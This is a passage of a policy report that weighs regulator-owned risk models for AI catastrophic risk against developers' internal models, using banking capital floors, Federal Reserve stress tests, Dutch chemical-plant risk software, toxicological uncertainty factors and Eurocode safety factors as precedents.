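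Once a bank reaches the floor, lowering its estimates further doesn't reduce its required capital. But that requirement then depends on the official table again, with its coarse categories. The floor also can't correct a table that is too lenient. If the official figure for an asset is 20 and the right one is 100, the floor is only 14.5. As a separate safeguard, the Committee requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of their risk weights.

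### Where the rules stand

Countries have adopted the 2017 package at different speeds. Canada introduced it, including the floor, in the second quarter of 2023, according to the *Basel III Capital Floor Technical Note* from OSFI, the country's banking supervisor. The EU began to apply most of it in January 2025 and is raising the floor each year until it reaches 72.5% in 2030. Also in January 2025, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed its version to January 2027.

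The United States has not finished its Basel III rules, but Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, testified on 1 December 2026 that the Fed expected to complete them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. At present, the largest US banks calculate their capital ratios with both the standardised approach and their own models, and the stricter result applies, which works like an output floor of 100%. Under the proposals of March 2026, these banks would stop using their own models for this purpose and would follow more detailed official requirements, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). A country that permits no internal models still complies with the Basel Committee's standards.

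An official formula can be strict or lenient. The American agencies estimated that their first proposal, in 2023, would raise the core capital requirement by 16% for the bank holding companies it affected. For the largest banks, a revised plan in 2024 would have raised it by 9%, and the 2026 proposals would lower it by up to 4.8%. These estimates cover somewhat different groups of banks, but all three plans were meant to implement the same international agreement. If a government owned the risk model for AI, a change of leadership could likewise alter every developer's duties at once.

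National differences in the Basel rules also make banks harder to compare across borders. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* describes how international banks must comply with several versions of the rules. If two countries each adopted a standardized risk model for AI, they could likewise reach different conclusions about the same system.

### What carries over to AI

The German evidence shows the danger of letting a developer's own risk estimate determine its duties. The banks' estimates were too low even though supervisors had approved the models and the banks knew that defaults would eventually reveal the errors. An AI developer would also be tempted to underestimate risk, and its errors would be less likely to be discovered.

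A regulator could borrow the output floor, but would have to choose the percentage. Suppose the official calculation gives 12,000 added deaths a year, as in Righetti's example, and the developer's internal model gives 2,000. A floor of 72.5% would raise the developer's figure to 8,700. Under the invented limits described earlier, the developer could then release its system with filters and stronger security. A floor of 85% would raise the figure to 10,200, and the developer would have to withhold the system. The uncertainty in the official estimate is far larger than the 1,500-death difference between these two results.

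Developers would probably also respond to gaps in the official figures, as banks do. If the official table assigned a large uplift to assistance with growing a virus and almost none to assistance with releasing it, a developer would have a reason to filter the first kind of request thoroughly and neglect the second.

Behn and colleagues could tell which estimates were wrong because companies default every year, and their data included almost 238,000 yearly observations of loans under banks' own models. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so banking provides good evidence that firms' estimates tend to fall when high estimates cost them money, but little evidence that an official model of AI catastrophes would be more accurate.

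The Basel Committee's treatment of rare defaults is a similarly ambiguous precedent. The Committee restricted banks' internal models where data were scarce. By the same reasoning, AI developers should have no discretion in modeling catastrophic risks, but the lack of data would make the regulator's figures less reliable too.

Regulators could still use two of the methods from banking without waiting for a disaster. The shared test on a hypothetical AI system, suggested earlier, would reveal disagreements between developers but not an error they all make. Regulators could also adapt the comparison of companies that borrowed from two banks by asking each developer to estimate the uplift from its rivals' systems as well as its own. If developers consistently gave their own systems lower figures than their rivals did, regulators would have reason to suspect bias, although a developer might also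 know more about its own safeguards.

Some AI risks occur often enough for a regulator to check its estimates more directly. Criminals carry out ransomware attacks every year, and insurers and police have partial records of the damage. The regulator could correct its official attack rates and damage figures by comparing them with those records, much as a bank supervisor can compare estimated and actual defaults.

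## What happens when the regulator runs the model? The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The official Basel table gives every loan of the same kind the same weight, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assesses the largest American banks individually. It collects detailed data from each bank, runs the data through its own risk models, and uses the result to set part of the bank's required capital. This is the closest working precedent for a regulator-owned risk model of AI.

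### From a bank's data to its capital requirement

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve generally tests banks with at least $100 billion in assets, the largest every year and the others every second year. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how a bank's data lead to a requirement:

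1. Banks report their loans, securities, income and costs on standard forms.
2. The Federal Reserve writes one recession scenario for all of them. For the 32 banks in the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed that unemployment would rise to 10%, house prices would fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%.
3. The Federal Reserve's models project each bank's losses, income and capital over the next two years. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock.
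4. The Federal Reserve takes the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point and adds a year of planned dividends. The result is the bank's stress capital buffer, which can't be less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.

Suppose a bank starts with a capital ratio of 12%, the Federal Reserve's models project that the ratio would fall as low as 8.8% in a hypothetical recession, and a year's dividends equal 0.6% of risk-weighted assets. The bank must then hold a buffer of 12 − 8.8 + 0.6 = 3.8% on top of the ordinary minimum. If a change to the models raised the projected low to 9.8%, the buffer would fall to 2.8%. The bank would need $1 billion less capital for every $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, even though its loans and the hypothetical recession had not changed.

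| Stress test | Closest part of the regulator-owned design for AI |
|---|---|
| Bank's data on standard forms | Developer's checkable inputs |
| Recession scenario | Threat scenarios |
| Federal Reserve's loss and income models | Uplift conversion and harm parameters |
| Stress capital buffer | Required safeguards |

Above its minimum, a bank's capital buffer rises gradually with projected losses, so a small model error leaves the bank with slightly too much or too little capital. Under tiered duties, such as the hypothetical limits for AI, a small error near a boundary could determine whether a developer may release its product.

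The largest banks must also run the scenario through their own models. Supervisors use these results to judge how well a bank plans for losses, but the results don't set its buffer.

### Why the Federal Reserve built its own models

The first stress test, during the financial crisis of 2009, started from the banks' own estimates because regulators had no time to build anything else. They examined 19 institutions, significantly adjusted the estimates, and told ten institutions to raise a total of $75 billion. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor and then at the Treasury, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that nine of the ten raised the money privately within six months.

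In each test after 2009, the Federal Reserve replaced more of the banks' estimates with its own. In *Stress testing after five years* (2014), Daniel Tarullo, a governor from 2009 to 2017, considered this perhaps the most important improvement to the test. In his last speech as a governor, *Departing Thoughts* (2017), he explained that supervisors struggle to tell whether a bank's internal model understates its risks, intentionally or not. The 2009 test had also shown that banks don't always know their own risks best, since some lacked even basic data on their firm-wide exposures.

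Testing all the banks at once also lets the Federal Reserve see whether the banking system could keep lending in a recession, which no bank could work out alone.

Large banks' capital has risen since the crisis from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more. Barr attributes part of the increase to the stress test. But regulators tightened several other capital rules in the same years, and the increase is little evidence of how accurate the Federal Reserve's models are.

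### The case for a secret model

For years, the Federal Reserve published its scenarios, each bank's results and a general description of its models, but not the full equations. Tarullo feared that banks would copy the official models instead of assessing their own risks, and that they would arrange their portfolios to do well on the test.

Some banks did so anyway. In the late 2010s, they bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because renewing them in an actual downturn would have been prohibitively expensive. Barr sees this episode as a warning against publishing more. It also shows the limits of secrecy, because the banks exploited the test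 without seeing the full models, and supervisors had to stop them by other means.

Someone still has to check a secret model. Tarullo describes a validation group of Federal Reserve experts who did not work on the stress tests, and a Model Validation Council of outside experts. Both groups could find mistakes, but a bank had to take its own result largely on trust.

### The lawsuit

Large banks complained that their capital requirements changed unpredictably from year to year, which forced them to hold extra capital. A bank could ask the Board of Governors, which runs the Federal Reserve, to reconsider its buffer. But the bank had to challenge a calculation it could not fully see, and the Board, which had made the calculation, also decided the appeal.

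In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Board, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios in draft for public comment. The Board announced the same month that it would propose to do so. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* quotes Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, who regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

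*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Board's staff, sets out the new procedure proposed in October 2025. The Board would publish every model's equations, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. It would invite comments on the next scenarios each October, and on any material change to a model before using it. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average by 0.1.

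The staff expected that outside experts would help improve the models and that banks would plan better once they understood how their business affected their requirements. They also acknowledged that consultation could delay changes while risks built up in areas that the models treated leniently. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, argues that publication would have considerable benefits and few drawbacks.

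Barr (2025) cast the only vote against the proposals and explained his reasons in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He expected banks to object only to whatever raised their requirements, so each round of comments would make the models more lenient. He also pointed out that the Board was relaxing three models before any comments had arrived. In the 2024 or 2025 test, the new versions would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Board replied that changes to its income model would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new income model would rely on the industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to inflate.

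Barr also cites the stress tests that regulators ran before 2008 on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that backed much of the US mortgage market. He says those tests became formulaic and failed to capture the growing risks.

### The new rules

In February 2026, the Board voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so that it could correct its models in response to comments before calculating new buffers. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the freeze was an example of the stagnation he had predicted because banks would hold capital based on old assessments.

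The comment period created another problem because the Board had published the draft scenarios before the date on which it would measure the banks' balance sheets. Another governor, Cook (2026), warned in *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that banks could use the gap "to change their answers to score better", for example by reshuffling their securities. The freeze removed most of the incentive in 2026. For later years, the staff proposed moving the measurement date from 31 December to 30 September, about two weeks before the Board publishes its draft scenarios. Banks would still know most of the models in advance. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes a supervisor who expects examiners to guard against such tactics by monitoring changes in banks' portfolios.

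Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported that the banks' combined capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any year since 2020. The banks may have become safer, or the test easier. Barr had already objected that the scenario was mild by past standards and that the Board had changed the models in ways that made the test less severe. We can't tell from the headline result which explanation is right, and the same doubt would arise whenever a regulator-owned risk model for AI produced better figures after a revision.

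The Board adopted the final rules on 30 September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*. From 2028, each bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two tests. The Board expects the rules to cut year-to-year swings in requirements by about half without materially changing total capital.

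Averaging alone could explain a reduction of that size. When a new result replaces the one from two years earlier, the average moves by only half the difference between them. If results vary randomly around a steady level, this halves the typical yearly change. The drawback is that when a bank suddenly takes on more risk, it will at first face only half the increase.

The trade associations dropped their case on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The first test with the published models will be in 2027, so nobody yet knows whether Barr's predictions about banks' behaviour are right.

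An American AI regulator that based binding duties on a secret risk model could face a similar lawsuit. For banks, Barr would prefer to separate the test from the requirement. Regulators would set higher fixed buffers by rule, and the Federal Reserve could keep its models secret and change them quickly because the results would no longer determine a bank's buffer. Barr concedes that fixed buffers would fit individual banks less well. For AI, this would resemble the arrangement that Koessler and colleagues recommend, in which capability thresholds are binding and the risk model is only advisory. They recommend it because they distrust the risk estimates, not because they want to keep the model secret.

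### One mistake in every result

Barr and the Board's staff both warn of a "model monoculture", in which every firm relies on the same risk model and a single mistake affects them all. To compare this with separate mistakes, suppose that five developers each have a system that would actually add 12,000 deaths a year, above the limit of 10,000. Suppose also that any risk model, official or internal, has a 10% chance of wrongly putting such a system below the limit. All of these numbers are invented.

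| | Five internal models with independent errors | One official risk model |
|---|---|---|
| No system wrongly passes | 59% | 90% |
| At least one wrongly passes | 41% | 10% |
| All five wrongly pass | 0.001% | 10% |
| Average number that wrongly pass | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For banks, the greatest concern is that all five fail, because an economy can cope with losing one large bank much more easily than losing all five. For AI, one failure may be enough to cause a disaster. If all five systems would help with the same attack, attackers need only one of them, so the official risk model is safer because the chance that at least one system fails is 10% instead of 41%. If the systems would help with different attacks, the harm adds up, and the official risk model makes five disasters at once much more likely.

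The example favors internal models by assuming that their errors are independent and no more common than the regulator's. The German banks' estimates tended to be wrong in the same direction because the banks had the same incentive. But the example also favors the regulator's model by leaving out how firms react to an official error. Barr expects banks to buy more of the assets that the published models treat too leniently, so the mistake would matter more after publication.

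With five internal models, a supervisor can notice when one result differs from the rest. A regulator with a single official risk model can recover some of this advantage by commissioning challenger models, which separate teams build to test the official one. If three teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing a system and the regulator uses the middle result, the overall chance of wrongly passing it falls to 2.8%. But if half of each team's 10% comes from evidence they all share, such as an estimate of how often terrorists attack, the overall chance stays above 5% however many teams take part.

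Banks' own stress tests can serve as challengers too, provided that banks don't simply imitate the Federal Reserve. Hirtle, Kovner and McKay, economists at the New York Fed, compared the banks' results with the Fed's for 2013 and 2014 because convergence could indicate that models were becoming less diverse.

Another safeguard is to vary the scenario. Cook wants to add exploratory scenarios that don't determine capital requirements, and the Federal Reserve has already used some, including one that combined high inflation with a weak economy. Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations will be tested against two market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. This protects against a badly chosen shock, but not against an error in the models that estimate the losses from both.

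Publishing the model reveals such errors to outside experts, but also to firms that could exploit them. The case for publishing is therefore stronger if the regulator can revise the model quickly, and the Federal Reserve's new comment procedure makes that harder.

### One calculation for every Dutch chemical plant

The Netherlands has gone further than the Federal Reserve in one respect by prescribing the software as well as the numbers. Dutch law limits the risk that plants with dangerous substances may impose on their neighbours. Wherever there are homes, the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone who stayed there all the time may not exceed one in a million. Companies' permits and towns' building plans therefore depend on where the calculated risk reaches that limit.

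Consultants used to choose their own software and assumptions, so two of them could draw different risk contours around the same plant. The Dutch government responded by prescribing a single program, Safeti-NL, and a manual for calculations under its external safety decree, Bevi. The manual sets the accident scenarios and how often each kind of equipment fails. For a pressurised storage tank, it sets a yearly chance of five in ten million that the entire contents escape at once, and the same chance that they escape within ten minutes. The company supplies facts that an inspector can check, such as the tank's size, contents and location.

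This made results much easier to reproduce and compare. Officials could rerun a company's calculation and focus on checking its inputs. But a standard failure rate describes a typical tank, so a company that maintains its tanks unusually well gets little credit for it.

An error in the standard rates would also affect every plant. The two rates for a pressurised tank add up to exactly one in a million, the same as the limit for homes. If such tanks failed twice as often as the rates assume, people living on the line around a plant where these tanks dominate the risk would face twice the legal limit. Comparing plants' calculations would not reveal the error, but records of actual tank failures might, although the worst failures are rare.

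## When may a firm replace an official default? Chemical risk assessment

A Dutch company must use the standard failure rate even if its tanks are unusually well kept. Chemical regulators are more flexible, prescribing default factors that apply until someone produces good enough evidence about a particular substance. How much control the regulator keeps depends on how good that evidence must be and who judges it.

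### Dividing by 100

Toxicologists can't ethically give people harmful doses of a food additive or pesticide to find out how much is safe, so they test animals. They find the highest dose at which they observe no harm and divide it by fixed factors. One factor of 10 allows for people being more sensitive than the animals, and another for some people being more sensitive than others. If rats show no harm at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people is 10 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.1 mg per kilogram a day.

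According to *New approach methodologies (NAMs) for the in vitro assessment of cleaning products*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adds more factors when the evidence is weak because a study found harm even at the lowest dose, a study was too short, or some types of study are missing. A factor of 10 for a study that lasted only 90 days would cut the acceptable dose in the example to 0.01 mg.

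Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2013), in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, trace the default factor of 100 to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration chose it arbitrarily. They meant it to cover differences between species and between people, and the chance that substances in food make each other more harmful. Regulators began to give today's explanation, 10 × 10, only in the 1970s and early 1980s. When the toxicologist Andrew Renwick later split each 10 into smaller parts, he chose parts that still multiplied to 100, so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants".

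### How much protection 100 gives

Later data suggest that neither factor of 10 is a worst case. Body size alone explains a sevenfold difference in sensitivity between mice and people and a fourfold difference between rats and people, which leaves little of the factor of 10 to cover other differences between species. In one comparison of 61 cancer drugs, for 37% of the drugs the dose that killed a tenth of the mice was more than ten times the dose patients could tolerate. The share was 19% for rats and 3% for dogs. Cancer drugs are an unusual sample, though, because doctors inject them into very ill patients.

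For differences between people, Martin and colleagues cite an estimate of how many would still react at a tenth of the dose that affects 5% of the population. It is about 8 in 100,000 for a typical chemical and more than 200 in 100,000 for the worst 5% of chemicals. A commonly proposed acceptable level is 1 in 100,000. The estimate is based mainly on data from healthy adults.

Martin and colleagues calculate from the best available data that dividing by 100 gives enough protection for about 85% of substances tested in rats and 76% of those tested in mice. In other calculations, the share of substances that need a larger factor ranges from under 5% to nearly 40%.

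The starting dose can also be too high, because a small study easily misses harm. If a dose harms one animal in ten, a study of ten animals has a 35% chance of finding no harm, while a study of 50 has a 0.5% chance. A company that runs a poor study can therefore end up with a higher limit. Many toxicologists prefer the benchmark dose method, which estimates the dose that causes a set amount of harm and uses the lower end of the estimate's statistical range. A small study gives a wider range and therefore a stricter limit, so companies have a reason to run better studies.

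### Replacing part of the 100

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) lets assessors replace one part of the default at a time. Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, give its current parts:

| | How much of the substance reaches the organ | How strongly the organ reacts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals compared with people | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
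| Differences between people | 3.16 | 3.16 | 10 |

A chemical-specific adjustment factor is a number, based on data about the substance, that replaces one of these parts. If measurements show that rats and people absorb and excrete a substance in the same way, the 4.0 becomes 1, the total falls from 100 to 25, and the acceptable dose in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.4 mg.

EFSA made this change for PBDEs, a group of flame retardants that accumulate in the body. It based its assessment on the amount of PBDEs in the body, so it did not need to allow for differences in how rats and people take up and excrete them. It has also used substance-specific data for several food additives, including phosphates and sulphites.

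Evidence can also raise the total. Some people have a slow version of CYP2D6, an enzyme that breaks down many drugs. Protecting 99% of them can require a factor of 52 instead of 3.16, according to research that Martin and colleagues review. In the example, the total would rise to about 1,640 and the acceptable dose would fall to 0.006 mg. A manufacturer has good reason to pay for the study that raises its limit to 0.4 mg, but little reason to check whether a slow enzyme breaks down its chemical.

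EFSA's experts may depart from any default if they explain why. They have kept the overall default uncertainty factor of 100 because regulators around the world use it and changing it would need international agreement. Bennekou and colleagues ask for an international group to examine the scientific basis of this factor, which Lehman and Fitzhugh proposed 72 years earlier.

### How strong must the evidence be?

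The US National Research Council has addressed defaults in three major reports. The first, in 1983, distinguished scientific findings from the choices an agency must make when those findings are lacking. McClellan, a toxicologist, describes such defaults as generic approaches based on general knowledge, used when there is no specific knowledge to the contrary.

The second report, published by the National Academies in 1994, urged EPA to state its defaults openly and explain when it would depart from them. The committee could not agree on how strict EPA should be about departures. Some members favoured "plausible conservatism", which would keep a cautious default for as long as it remained scientifically plausible. Others wanted EPA to replace defaults as specific scientific evidence became available. In an appendix, they argued that debating which cautious assumption to use was a poor substitute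 for finding and doing the research that would settle the matter.

In 2009, the National Academies' *Science and Decisions* took a middle position, recommending that EPA replace a default when the alternative is "clearly superior". The choice of standard matters when evidence is good but incomplete. Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that a factor of 3 is enough for some substance and a 30% chance that it needs the default of 10. A regulator that chooses the more likely option would switch to 3 and more than triple the permitted dose, while one that follows plausible conservatism would keep the 10. Under the 2009 standard, the regulator would have to decide whether a 70% chance of being enough makes 3 clearly superior.

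*Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that defaults must be "hard". Anyone who wants to depart from one should need strong evidence and should also show that the alternative still serves the policy's purpose. The paper's reason is that senior officials can't make every decision themselves, and defaults stop their staff from unwittingly making different choices.

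The 2009 report also proposed redefining the acceptable dose. A limit of 0.1 mg doesn't show how many people would fall ill at 0.1 mg or at 0.2 mg. A capability threshold likewise leaves the expected harm unstated. The committee proposed replacing the fixed factors with probability distributions where the data allow, and defining the limit as the dose at which, for example, no more than 1 person in 100,000 would be harmed, with 95% confidence. Regulators could then estimate how much harm a stricter limit would prevent.

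### When the legislature sets the default

Congress set one default itself, in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. The Act requires EPA to apply another factor of 10 for pesticides to protect infants and children, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe. In the example, this factor would lower the acceptable dose from 0.1 to 0.01 mg.

The evidence for the extra factor is mixed. In its favor, routine long-term studies don't expose very young animals, and newborns clear many drugs slowly. But in one review of rodent cancer studies, younger animals were more susceptible in 37% of cases and older ones in 53%. Congress could decide what happens when data are missing without settling this question. Under the law, the extra margin stays unless someone shows that it is unnecessary. Without the law, someone would have to show that a pesticide endangers children more than adults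 before EPA tightened the limit.

### Ethylene oxide and the end of a central programme

Critics of defaults argue that regulators stack one cautious assumption on another. If each assumption is in fact cautious, the caution does compound. The product of two independent factors that each cover 95% of substances covers about 99%, and the product of four covers about 99.95%, assuming lognormal distributions of equal width. The data on the factor of 100 suggest that its parts fall short of 95% coverage, but other assumptions in a risk assessment may be more cautious.

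Ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises medical equipment, shows how long such a dispute can last. EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which supplied toxicity values to the whole agency, published its value for the gas in 2016. Almost ten years later, in March 2026, EPA questioned that value in a proposal to reconsider emission limits for sterilisation plants. *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026) summarises the agency's argument that the choice of dose-response curve, together with the use of a statistical upper limit, could make the gas look up to five times as dangerous as it is.

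Fotouhi, EPA's deputy administrator, also reports the criticism that the IRIS value is at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the human body. A fivefold correction would still leave it at least 2,000 times lower. However, the natural level does not show that a small additional exposure is harmless. *Science and Decisions* explains that if background exposure already contributes to disease, even a small addition can increase the number of cases.

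Fotouhi's memo, dated 27 April 2026, covers far more than one gas. It moves responsibility for setting toxicity values from IRIS to the offices that write regulations. He argues that choosing a default factor involves policy as well as science, and that the right choice depends on the law an office is applying. In September 2025, EPA had already begun to break up the research office that housed IRIS, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). The following February, the head of the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, called for an end to IRIS "once and for all", according to Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026).

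The memo also tells EPA's offices to review past decisions that relied on IRIS, which has produced more than 500 assessments. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and EPA, predicts in Salon's *A huge setback* (2026) that companies will cite the memo to challenge rules they dislike. EPA replies that nobody may ignore existing rules and that any change to a standard requires public participation. State programmes that use IRIS values must now decide whether to keep them or develop their own, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

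EPA could do this by memo because Congress never wrote IRIS into law, but only Congress can repeal the children's factor. A government that wants its AI parameters to survive a change of leadership would need to write into law at least who sets them and how.

### When missing data count as zero

A regulator's method can also be too lenient, especially where it has no default. Lehman and Fitzhugh's factor of 100 was supposed to allow for substances that make each other more harmful. In 1981, international pesticide experts decided that such interactions required no general change to the method, partly because they had very little data on them. In practice, this treated the extra risk from mixtures as zero. Even without interactions, if 100 substances each harm 0.01% of people independently, together they harm about 1%.

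Unstudied chemicals get the most lenient treatment. The National Academies noted in 2009 that many chemicals on the market had never been evaluated. These may face no limit, while a chemical with one short animal study may be limited to 1,000 times below the dose that seemed harmless. A manufacturer can then escape a strict limit by switching to a less-studied chemical.

Regulators disagree about how to handle smaller gaps. EPA has a factor for missing studies. EFSA recommends no standard number and leaves the choice to expert judgement in each case. This suits unusual substances better but makes the result harder to predict.

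### The same rat study in Europe

Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, companies calculate safe levels for the substances they register. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) recommends defaults and prefers substance-specific information where it exists. Martin and colleagues list both agencies' defaults, which give different limits if the study in the example lasted only 90 days:

| | EPA | ECHA |
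|---|---|---|
| Rats compared with people | 10 | 10 (4 for body size × 2.5) |
| Differences between people | 10 | 10 |
| Study too short | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |
| Acceptable dose from 10 mg | 0.01 mg | 0.05 mg |

The whole fivefold difference comes from how each agency treats missing data. ECHA also recommends an extra factor of up to 10 when studies have not properly examined effects on children, but only after an assessor concludes that the data are inadequate. In the US, the extra factor applies to pesticides unless the data are good enough to justify removing it.

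Even the factor for differences between people depends on who chooses it. Before REACH took effect, an industry-funded centre recommended 5, while German authorities recommended 25.

### Defaults for AI

The philosophers Clausen and Cantwell observe in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* that people use safety factors partly because they can't or won't postpone a decision. An AI regulator would often be in that position. Righetti, for instance, had no trial of people with doctorates to draw on, and assumed that AI would double their laboratory success rate. A regulator could use that assumption as a default until someone runs the trial.

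If developers may replace a default, the regulator should set it above its best estimate. Suppose four AI systems would raise attackers' chance of success by 1, 1, 3 and 3 percentage points, and the default is the average, 2. The developers of the two safer systems submit accurate studies and have their figures reduced to 1. The other two submit nothing and keep the 2. The official figures now add up to 6 points, although the true total is 8. With a default of 3, the same submissions would give the correct total. Martin and colleagues similarly argue that cautious defaults for chemicals give companies a reason to produce better data. However, a small developer that can't afford an uplift study might face stricter duties than its system warrants.

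The regulator could also require developers to submit evidence that is unfavorable to them. Fotouhi notes that EPA's pesticide office receives extensive data because its regulations require them. An AI regulator could likewise specify the studies in advance and require developers to report every result, including those from trials they abandoned. If a developer skipped a required test, the regulator could assume the highest uplift in the official table, because assuming zero would reward the developer for skipping the test.

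If a developer could replace a default by stating a reason and judging that reason itself, the official risk model would in effect be an internal model with suggested starting values. The regulator would keep control if it had to find the new number clearly better before the developer could use it. It could also let developers challenge only what they can measure, such as their own systems' uplift, and not the official attack rate.

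## Can a simple rule carry a calibrated margin? Partial safety factors in building codes

Lehman and Fitzhugh chose their factor of 100 without stating how many people it should protect. Structural engineers also rely on fixed factors, but their codes state a target probability of failure. An engineer designing an ordinary beam never calculates that probability. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by having developers multiply a test score by an official number and compare the result with a limit.

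### How an engineer checks a beam

The Eurocodes are Europe's standards for designing buildings and bridges. BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the standard EN 1990, sets out the basic check. The engineer multiplies each load on a beam by a factor, divides the beam's strength by another, and checks that the resulting load does not exceed the resulting strength. The recommended load factor is 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the building's own weight, and 1.5 for variable loads, such as people, furniture and snow.

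Suppose a beam carries a permanent load of 100 kilonewtons (kN), the weight of about ten tonnes, and a variable load of 60 kN. The design load is 1.35 × 100 + 1.5 × 60 = 225 kN. If the beam's strength is 270 kN and its material factor is 1.2 (both figures are invented), the design strength is 270 ÷ 1.2 = 225 kN, so the beam just passes.

The starting figures already include some caution. CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), the European standards body's draft of the next edition, typically sets the strength at a value that only 5% of such beams would fall below, and the variable load from nature or the occupants at a value exceeded in only 2% of years.

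Engineers also avoid adding one worst case to another. If wind adds 20 kN to the same beam, the standard multiplies it by 0.6 as well as by 1.5, because the strongest wind is unlikely to coincide with the heaviest crowd. The wind then adds 18 kN to the design load instead of 30 kN.

Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, tells engineers that such standards deal with uncertainty only implicitly, through these factors and cautious starting values.

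### The probability behind the check

Let R be the beam's strength and E the highest load it meets in 50 years. The beam fails if the margin g = R − E is zero or less. If R and E are independent and follow normal distributions, so does g. The reliability index β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

β = μ_g / σ_g = (μ_R − μ_E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²)

P(failure) = P(g ≤ 0) = P((g − μ_g)/σ_g ≤ −β) = Φ(−β)

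Here μ is a mean, σ a standard deviation, and Φ the cumulative standard normal distribution. Suppose beams like the one above have an average strength of 322 kN with a standard deviation of 32 kN, and the highest load averages 170 kN with a standard deviation of 24 kN. The margin averages 152 kN, its standard deviation is √(32² + 24²) = 40 kN, and β is 152 ÷ 40 = 3.8. Since Φ(−3.8) is 0.000072, about 7 such beams in 100,000 would fail within 50 years.

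That is the Eurocode's target for homes and offices. The standard sets different targets for structures whose collapse would kill fewer or more people, and suggests adjusting the load factors slightly as one way to meet them.

| Type of structure | Target β over 50 years | Implied failures per 100,000 | Load factors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm buildings, greenhouses | 3.3 | 48 | 0.9 |
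| Homes, offices | 3.8 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Grandstands, concert halls | 4.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

A 10% change in the load factors corresponds to a roughly sevenfold or eightfold change in the probability of failure, so a committee whose factors are off by 10% can end up far from its target failure probability.

The right factor depends on how much the material's strength varies. The standard sets the design strength 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the average, while the strength that 5% of samples fall below is 1.64 standard deviations below it. The factor is the ratio of this 5% value to the design strength. For a normal distribution, it is 1.08 if the standard deviation is 5% of the average, 1.20 if it is 10%, and 1.71 if it is 20%. Someone has to test enough samples to estimate this variation.

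### Where the factors come from

Calibration means choosing factors so that typical structures come close to the target. In the procedure the CEN draft describes, code writers select a set of reference structures, pick trial factors, design every structure with them, and calculate each structure's β. They then add up the squared differences from the target, giving some structures more weight than others, and repeat the process with adjusted factors until the total is as small as possible. National standards bodies do this work, and designers only use the resulting factors.

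Squaring the differences matters because a good average can hide a weak group. Suppose one set of factors gives indices of 3.2, 3.9 and 4.6 for three kinds of building, and another gives 3.6, 3.8 and 4.1. Both average close to the target of 3.8, but the kind of building with an index of 3.2 fails almost ten times as often as the target allows. The squared differences from the target add up to 1.01 for the first set and 0.13 for the second.

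Most of the Eurocode's factors are based mainly on a long tradition of building, as BSI's text acknowledges, and did not come from such a loop. The draft for the next edition also lets code writers take the target from existing structures whose safety they consider satisfactory. This kind of calibration mostly preserves the safety level engineers had already reached, and the probability describes that level afterwards.

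*Target Reliability*, by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, describes a more ambitious way to set the target, which is to optimise it. Extra material costs money but reduces the expected loss, so one can look for the point where further spending stops being worthwhile. The committee adds that this works mainly when financial losses outweigh deaths, injuries and cultural losses. AI catastrophes do not meet that condition, because deaths would dominate the losses.

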